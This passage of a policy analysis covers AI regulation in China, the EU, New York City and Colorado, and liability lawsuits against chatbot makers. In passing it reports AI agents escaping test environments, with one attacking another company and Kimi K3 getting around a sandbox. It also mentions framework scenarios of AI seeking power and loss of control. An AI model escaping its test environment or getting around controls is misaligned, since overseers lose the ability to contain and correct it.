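One duty in the interim measures applies to misuse. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must act, for example by suspending the account, and must keep records and report to the authorities. This could catch a careless terrorist who uses a public chatbot, but only if the provider notices.

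### Labels, companions and the Cybersecurity Law

China has added several binding rules since 2023, mostly on everyday harms. Labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The labels should help against faked videos and voice scams, at least when the scammer uses a compliant tool, but they don't make instructions for a weapon any less dangerous.

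The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The new article supports AI research and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. *AI Safety in China #23*, a briefing from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, treats the article as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. The amendment also raised some fines, which matters for chatbot providers because the interim measures apply penalties from this law.

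In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a rule on AI companions, which applies from 15 July. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another Concordia briefing, the final version strengthened child protection but loosened other requirements. It covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but the final rule requires only that services take necessary measures.

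China still has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Some of the proposals published by legal scholars address extreme risks, but the government has not said whether its law will do so.

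### The frameworks that discuss catastrophe

In *AI Policy in China*, Ng sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulation to voluntary standards. Catastrophic risk appears mostly at the voluntary end, above all in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 publishes the framework under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since 2024.

The first version said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, made this more specific. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that in its scenario, a sudden leap in intelligence comes before the AI starts gathering resources and power. Version 2.0 also covers the use of AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and adds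 "preventing loss of control" as a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected that principle to threats to human survival.

The national standard omits these dangers. The framework that includes them comes from the same committee that administers the standard, but it does not legally bind companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls version 2.0 of the framework a "useful datapoint" on how China's policy community thinks, and suggests that it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

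TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether the technology outpaces their ability to predict and control it. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of AI agents. But the framework also describes promoting innovation as the "first priority". Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that companies and research institutes helped draft the framework.

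Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Every large provider in China depends on the CAC for its filing, so a company might follow the voluntary framework to stay on good terms with the office that approves its products. It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens.

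In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies jointly issued more practical guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does.

### What Chinese developers have published

Some Chinese companies also signed voluntary international commitments in Seoul in 2024, and several signed a domestic set organised by a state research institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek was absent when companies renewed the domestic commitments in July 2025.

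The renewal took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s.

The most substantial Chinese document on frontier risk seems to be the risk management framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia. The lab published it in 2025, together with the results of its own evaluations.

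Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, an index of its briefings, lists more activity in 2026, including a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, a new safety department at ByteDance and work by DeepSeek on agents that cheat at their tasks. In May, however, Concordia found that safety against loss of control had stagnated across the frontier models it monitors, although safeguards against misuse were improving. Its risk indices rose severalfold in August. *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests by a state-affiliated think tank in which most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The filing procedure has no category for hacking, so it gives developers little reason to strengthen those safeguards.

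### Internal use, private models and open weights

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. If an agent being tested in a Beijing laboratory escaped and attacked another company, as American agents did in July, the developer would not have breached the measures, though ordinary computer intrusion law could apply afterwards. The May guidelines are relevant to such a test, but they look more like advice than a condition for running one.

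The exemption also covers any model, however capable, that a company keeps for its own research. A service that a Chinese company sells only abroad is outside the measures because its users are not in mainland China. This exclusion makes sense if the purpose is to control what people in China read, but much less sense if the purpose is to guard against a pathogen, which could reach China from anywhere.

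Open-weight models are a bigger gap, since Chinese developers release some of the world's best. The measures regulate services, so a developer that runs a chatbot on its model in Shanghai must file the chatbot, but on a plain reading the developer can publish the model's weights without filing anything. Anyone who downloads the weights can then train away the refusals the chatbot needed to pass its tests.

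The standard has rules for models that run on a phone or other device. The provider must include a keyword filter, keep safety logs and send out updates. These rules depend on the provider staying in contact with the device, and nobody does that when a stranger has copied the model file.

In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Checking the model's text answers to a bank of questions would not have revealed that behaviour.

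There is a case for not restricting open-weight models. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful. The Chinese government seems to accept this argument, or at least the commercial argument for open weights. It introduced export controls on AI in October, but Concordia summarizes them as "not the end of open weight".

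### Is China turning towards frontier safety?

People who follow Chinese policy disagree about how much has changed. Those who see a turn can cite President Xi Jinping's statement in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, cites tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases, which she describes as part of a decade-long strategy. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs a new standards group on AI safety and wants it to anticipate frontier risks, and that a state-backed benchmark now includes such risks.

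The sceptics look at what companies have to do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued, when version 2.0 of the framework appeared, that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding law and was keeping its influence through yearly updates. The think tank that tested coding models acknowledges loss of control as a risk but gives it medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. Chen's (2026) *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reported that a safety benchmark officials were building in July was aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

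The sceptics are right about the law as of December 2026. Nothing in the filing procedure, the standard or the amended Cybersecurity Law requires developers to test for catastrophic risk. Some of the official alarm concerns foreign models. In September the state security minister warned about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and filing in China would not make either model safer. Much of the evidence for a policy shift comes from briefings by Concordia, which helped write the Shanghai framework and wants China to take frontier risk seriously, though it also reports facts that point the other way.

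Still, China could add catastrophic risks to its approval process more easily than most governments could create such a process. TC260 could put weapons and cyberattacks on the list of risks and require a model to pass each category separately. That would need no new law, but it might not be quick, since the current standard took effect 21 months after the technical document it was based on.

Useful tests would also need people who can run them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that bodies with authority over AI in both China and the United States lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. Staff with a list of questions can check whether a chatbot insults a national hero, but checking whether a model could help build a pathogen requires biologists. Even a good test would apply only to services for the Chinese public unless the government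 narrowed the exemption in Article 2.

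## Standards and audits for AI that decides about people

The main European and American laws on deployment harms cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or a visit from the police, whereas China's filing procedure tests what a chatbot tells the public. The EU's AI Act has a long chapter on such decision software, Colorado passed an act on it in 2024, and New York City has had a law on hiring tools in force since July 2023. In December 2026 the EU chapter still did not apply, and Colorado had repealed its act before it took effect. New York City's law, which has worked badly, is therefore the best available evidence on how such rules work in practice.

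### The EU's high-risk uses

Under the AI Act, a system can be "high-risk" because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check before sale, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its maker intends it for a sensitive use. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, refers to the eight areas of use in the Act's Annex III:

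| Area | Example of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Face recognition that identifies people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in a city's water supply |
| Education | Software that marks exams or decides admissions |
| Employment | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Essential services | Credit scoring, or deciding who qualifies for benefits |
| Law enforcement | A tool that predicts who may become a victim of crime |
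| Migration and borders | A tool that helps assess asylum claims |
| Justice and elections | A system that helps a judge apply the law to a case |

A maker can claim an exception for a tool that poses no significant risk, such as software that only converts CVs into a standard format. Before selling the tool, the maker must write down its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasons. The exception never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. According to the European Commission, it also doesn't cover systems that recommend candidates to employers, because the recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

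Most of the duties fall on the maker, or provider. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must:

- look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life, and reduce them;
- check its training data for errors and bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions for use;
- make the system keep logs, so that someone can later reconstruct what it did;
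- design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

The employer, as the deployer, must follow the system's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for faults, keep the logs and tell applicants that it is using the system. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use such a system.

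The maker of the ranking software checks its own compliance, and nobody outside the company has to review a hiring tool before an employer uses it. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines. Among the eight areas, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

### How a standard becomes evidence of compliance

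The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be or how much bias in the data is too much. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

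The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* limits the presumption to what the standard covers. If a standard describes how to test accuracy but not how to check data for bias, a company that follows it still has to show by other means that its data are good enough. Companies may also comply without using the standards, but few small companies would want to, because they would have to invent a method and defend it to a regulator. The standards matter even more for biometric systems, because a maker can assess itself only if it applies them, and otherwise must go to an outside body.

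Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were already drafting standards for the AI Act in 2024, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Two years later the standards were still not ready, more because AI is hard to standardise than because the committees were slow. Engineers agree on how to test a steel beam, but there is no agreed test for whether a hiring tool is fair. Suppose a job requires a licence that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants hold. A tool that picks exactly the licence holders makes no mistakes, but it selects women at two-thirds of the rate for men. A tool that selects equal shares of both has to reject some licensed men or accept some unlicensed women. A standards committee has to turn such conflicts, which courts decide case by case, into requirements that a programmer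 can check.

The decision also depends on how people use the software. A recruiter may follow the ranking blindly or never look below the top ten names, so the same tool can be harmless in one office and discriminatory in another.

### The Omnibus delay

The EU responded by postponing the rules. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date for the eight areas of use from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices got until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, only nine days before the first of the old deadlines.

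The preamble gives two reasons for the delay: the standards were missing, and member states had been slow to set up their own authorities. According to the preamble, these problems would together have raised companies' costs by more than keeping the original date could justify. That argument is reasonable for a small company, which could have spent heavily on a method that the eventual standard ruled out. But the delay also affects people rejected by a biased tool in 2027. They can still bring a case under discrimination and data protection law, but the duties to keep logs and tell applicants about the software would have made that much easier.

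The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again, but many tools will remain exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Most software changes often, and a significant design change ends the exemption, though companies will have some incentive to describe their updates as small.

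The National Law Review warns against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. The Act's bans, such as the one on unfairly scoring people in ways that threaten their rights, became enforceable in August 2026. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

### What a use-based standard leaves out

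The high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the standards have to turn those aims into technical checks. The Omnibus preamble lists problems the requirements address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. All of these are ways a system can fail the people it is supposed to serve. A model could avoid all of them and still give a terrorist accurate instructions for growing a virus.

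The entry for critical infrastructure comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, but it too depends on the intended use. It covers an AI system that helps run a power grid safely, but not a model that breaks into the grid from outside, because that would not be the product's stated purpose.

The rules also apply only to products. The agents that escaped during testing in 2026 had no buyer, deployer or listed intended purpose, so authorities would have had nothing to inspect under the high-risk chapter even if it had been in force.

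European legislators can write rules that cover more than a system's intended use. The new ban on intimate images applies to a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could conceivably use the same wording for help with nerve agents. But the ban applies only once a company puts the system on the market or into service, and according to the preamble, it should not stop providers from developing the underlying capability. This approach is sensible for images, which do no harm until someone makes them, but it would be a poor model for loss of control, where developing and testing the capability can itself be dangerous.

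### NIST's framework and standards for frontier models

The best-known American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. This voluntary framework organises a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Following it carries no legal presumption by itself, though legislators can attach one. Colorado's 2024 act, for instance, would have let companies rely on the framework as part of a legal defence.

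NIST's approach also begins with use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations following it answer questions about why they are developing the system, who has a stake in it and what matters in the setting where people will use it. A bank can answer those questions about a credit model, but the developer of a general-purpose model can answer them only vaguely. NIST partly addressed this in 2024 with a supplement on generative AI, also voluntary, that includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks it covers.

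Ziosi and colleagues find that most standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier models and suit narrow systems. Several groups are now trying to fill the gap:

- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the UK's AI Security Institute publish technical guidance that they can update easily.
- Researchers have proposed whole frameworks, one of which adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation. Shanghai AI Lab's framework with Concordia belongs here too.
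- Public bodies have produced the EU's Code of Practice, China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the NIST supplement.

Ziosi and colleagues worry that these efforts will duplicate or contradict each other. They sort the unsolved problems by cause. In some cases scientists do not yet agree on the answer, in others the habits of AI laboratories clash with established risk management, and in the rest everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it. A standard can help a lot in the last case. For example, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a model, although this is an agreed practice. A standard would help less where the science is unsettled, because its requirements would mostly be guesses.

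A poorly chosen test in a standard could do harm in the EU, because Article 40 presumes that general-purpose models that meet the standard comply with the law. If the test for loss of control were weak, a developer that passed it could use this presumption against a regulator who suspected that its model was dangerous. Committees could not agree in time on how to check hiring software, which does one job, and this suggests that a good standard for frontier models, which do thousands, is some way off.

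### New York City's law on hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

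The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure. The idea was that applicants would avoid unfair employers and publicity would push companies towards fairer tools.

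In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how this worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask what the students had missed.

| | Employers | With an audit report | With a notice |
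|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No job in the city at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample leans towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The true figures are probably somewhat higher. But the students were trained and knew what to look for, so an ordinary applicant would usually have found less.

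Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but they note that employers had good reason to. An employer that committed one violation every day would pay at most $547,500 a year under the city's law, while publishing a bad impact ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination suit.

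*Auditing the Audits*, a later study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), also found problems in the audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software. Some employers had posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the old one disappeared.

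Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 10 of 50 people who did not state their sex. The audit would report that women advanced at 0.9 times the rate of men, which looks acceptable. In the worst case, which a reader of the audit could not rule out, all 50 of the people who did not state their sex were women, and the real ratio was 0.73.

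### How employers' discretion weakened the law

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and conclude that the law does not apply. One company may need an audit while another using the same software on the same applicant does not.

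When an employer has published nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or has an audit it has not published. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", which gives the Wright study its title. They could count the employers that complied, but they could not say how many of the other 373 had broken the law. Of the 26 companies that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and some of those were surely right.

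In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's public hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

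Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. It was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply. Companies that had published nothing would be checked only if someone complained, and an applicant who has never heard of the tool is unlikely to complain about it. One test caller was told to send complaints to the employer.

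The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had the resources only to follow up complaints. The first point is weak, because a law designed like this produces little evidence of non-compliance even when violations are common. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits and gains from stricter enforcement, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department could have acted but rarely did.

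The law still has some value. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, and Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit may be to make companies stop and consider what their software does. To improve the law, they suggest defining coverage by what the software is for, regardless of how much weight a recruiter claims to give it. The EU's list does roughly this. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if the employer also holds interviews, and a maker that wants an exception must leave a written record that officials can inspect. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires another study of these tools.

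### Colorado's act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The Act was the first US law to place such broad duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions.

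The legislature first delayed the act's start from February to June 2026. The industry and the federal government continued to oppose it, and a federal lawsuit by xAI added to the pressure (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the new date, Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced the 2024 act, which will now never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must still tell people about the tools, keep records and provide human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law also prevents companies from using contracts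 to pass on the cost of their own discrimination, as a software vendor might to its customers.

It is due to start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| Question | EU high-risk chapter | New York City | Colorado's new act |
|---|---|---|---|
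| Who is bound | Makers and users of the system | Employers and employment agencies | Developers and deployers |
| What triggers the duty | An intended use on the list | The tool carries enough weight in a hiring or promotion decision | The tool materially influences an important decision |
| When it acts | Before sale and during use | Before use, then every year | Mostly around the decision itself |
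| What the authority can do | Fine the company or take the system off the market | Impose daily penalties | Seek penalties in court |
| Who checks | Usually the maker, then national authorities | An auditor the employer hires; the city, after complaints | The attorney general |

Colorado's trigger could give companies some of the discretion that weakened New York City's law, because whether a score "materially" influenced a decision depends on what happened inside the company. But the wording is probably broader than New York City's, since a tool can influence a decision without outweighing every other factor. An employer that decides it is exempt may also have to defend that decision to the state attorney general, who has more lawyers than a city consumer department.

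### What this implies for frontier developers

Like Local Law 144, California's disclosure law for frontier developers requires companies to publish information about risk but does not limit the risk itself. About one company in twenty complied with Local Law 144, but that does not show that compliance with California's law will be as low.

That figure does not apply to frontier AI developers. New York City has a vast number of employers, and officials had no list of those using the tools. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and people who follow the subject can name them. If one of them took down its safety framework, journalists and rival companies would notice within days, and the attorney general would hear about it without a hotline.

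Null compliance could still arise for individual models. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so an outsider who finds no report for a new model cannot tell whether the developer broke California's law or the model fell below the law's compute threshold. Because the threshold is a number, a developer has less room for argument than an employer deciding whether a score was the most important factor in a decision.

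The Comptroller's findings about quality are the most worrying for frontier regulation. City officials missed most of the potential problems in documents that consist largely of simple fractions. A frontier developer's claim that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a pathogen is far harder to check. Public attention means many people will read the developer's report, but few could find a mistake in it.

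Developers, like employers, have reason to fear lawsuits. If a developer publishes an alarming test result, anyone who later sues it can use that result as evidence, so its lawyers may prefer a vaguer report or a less thorough test. Illinois may reduce this problem by sending the full audit to officials and only a summary to the public. A promise of immunity would reduce it further but would leave people injured by the model worse off.

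Public scrutiny also doesn't reach models that a company uses only internally. These models have no rejected applicants to complain about them, so the company's own staff are the people most likely to report a problem. That makes the narrow whistleblower protection in California's law a more serious weakness than it would be in a law on hiring.

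## Liability: the lawsuits over chatbots

People who sue over chatbots can usually prove much more than applicants rejected by hiring software can, because the conversations are in writing. Since 2024, families have filed a growing number of lawsuits claiming that a chatbot contributed to a death or a mental breakdown.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model to make users emotionally dependent. It also alleges that OpenAI previously required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, then replaced this rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation.

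The complaint makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and the other over its lack of warnings. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. Two more claims allege negligence on the same grounds, so the family must show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death (the parents' own loss) and "survival" (what Adam could have sued over had he lived). The parents want damages, including punitive damages, and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

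OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The family's lawyer, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), said the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use.

### Rulings, settlements and changes to the products

An early question is whether a chatbot is a product, since courts have usually treated software as a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge treated the app as a product so long as the defect lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed. The judge was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

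The distinction between ideas and design helps plaintiffs who complain about features that foster dependence. It is less helpful to someone harmed by a weapon made with a chatbot's accurate instructions, because those instructions look more like ideas than design. The victim would have to argue that the chatbot was defective because it lacked a safeguard.

Whether a chatbot counts as a product may matter less than it seems. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the plaintiffs in a California case over social media addiction won on negligence even though the court kept their product liability claims from the jury.

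Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. The terms are secret and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). A settlement compensates the family without producing a ruling that later courts could follow.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings there. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case over a murder-suicide. The ruling was procedural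 and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

Companies changed their products while these cases were pending. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating chatbots' effects on children. But these cases show liability working under fairly good conditions. Although the victim is known, the evidence is on the company's servers, and the defendant can pay, the changes came after the deaths.

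### Shooters, stalkers and escaped agents

Some newer suits concern people who never used the chatbot. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

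Developers could raise the same defence after a terrorist attack with a biological weapon. It might be weaker there, because their own safety reports discuss that danger, which makes it hard to call such an attack unforeseeable.

Courts can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But the woman who asked for the order could identify the person threatening her and the product he used, which people at risk from a future pandemic cannot do.

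The escapes of 2026 have also come up in lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly for making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the suits also cite rogue agents, and that Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests its agents.

In November four non-profits went further and asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and that "Defendants must be stopped". An injunction would let the court act before a disaster. But the judge would have to work out what safe development requires, and then supervise five highly technical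 companies without an inspectorate.

### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell explained when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The choice depends on four things:

| Shavell's condition | Injury by a chatbot | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The developer | The developer knows the model; governments may know more about weapons |
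| Whether the injurer can pay for all the harm | Usually, if it is a large company | Probably not |
| Whether anyone will sue it successfully | Often, since the victim and the product are known | Doubtful if nobody can trace the attack to a model |
| Administrative cost | Courts do nothing until someone complains | Inspectors cost money every year, even if no disaster happens |

Shavell thought that two of his four conditions generally favour liability. A company that knows its own technology can choose precautions better than an official can, and courts spend money only on actual disputes. The other two favour regulation, because a company has too little reason to be careful if it could not pay for the damage or would probably escape a suit. He concluded that many activities need both liability and regulation.

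The most serious difficulty with liability for AI catastrophes is that the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay at most $50 million a year, or 5% of the expected harm.

Suppose a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. Society would gain $500 million a year, but the developer's expected bill would fall by only $25 million. A developer that cared only about money would not buy the precaution. It would also have no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one, since either would bankrupt it.

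A much richer defendant would have a better incentive. Alphabet is worth more than $1 trillion, so it could in principle cover the damages in this example. But at $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion before counting any economic damage.

Developers are more likely to escape lawsuits over some catastrophes than others. If a terrorist used a closed model, its developer may have a record of the conversation that a court could order it to produce, but there may be no such record if the terrorist ran an open-weight model on a private computer. A victim would also have to show that the attacker would not have succeeded with just textbooks and a search engine.

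### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to address developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. When a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, so that developers pay for that risk before the catastrophe happens.

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer worth $50 billion and does $2 million of damage to another company, and the court finds that the developer's conduct also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The developer could not pay $950 billion of the damages from such a disaster, so the court would add 0.01% of that sum, or $95 million, to the $2 million award. The developer would then have a reason to prevent escapes while it is still solvent.

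The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have trouble estimating the 1 in 10,000 probability. Experts disagree about such probabilities by factors of a hundred or more, and the award would vary by the same factor. California also normally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In this example they would be more than 47 times the compensation. Weil's plan would therefore need changes to the law, and perhaps a different constitutional argument. It could also encourage companies to hide near misses, which officials badly need to know about.

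### Insurance and strict liability

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers. An insurer with its own money at stake might inspect a laboratory and charge a higher annual premium if it found poor containment.

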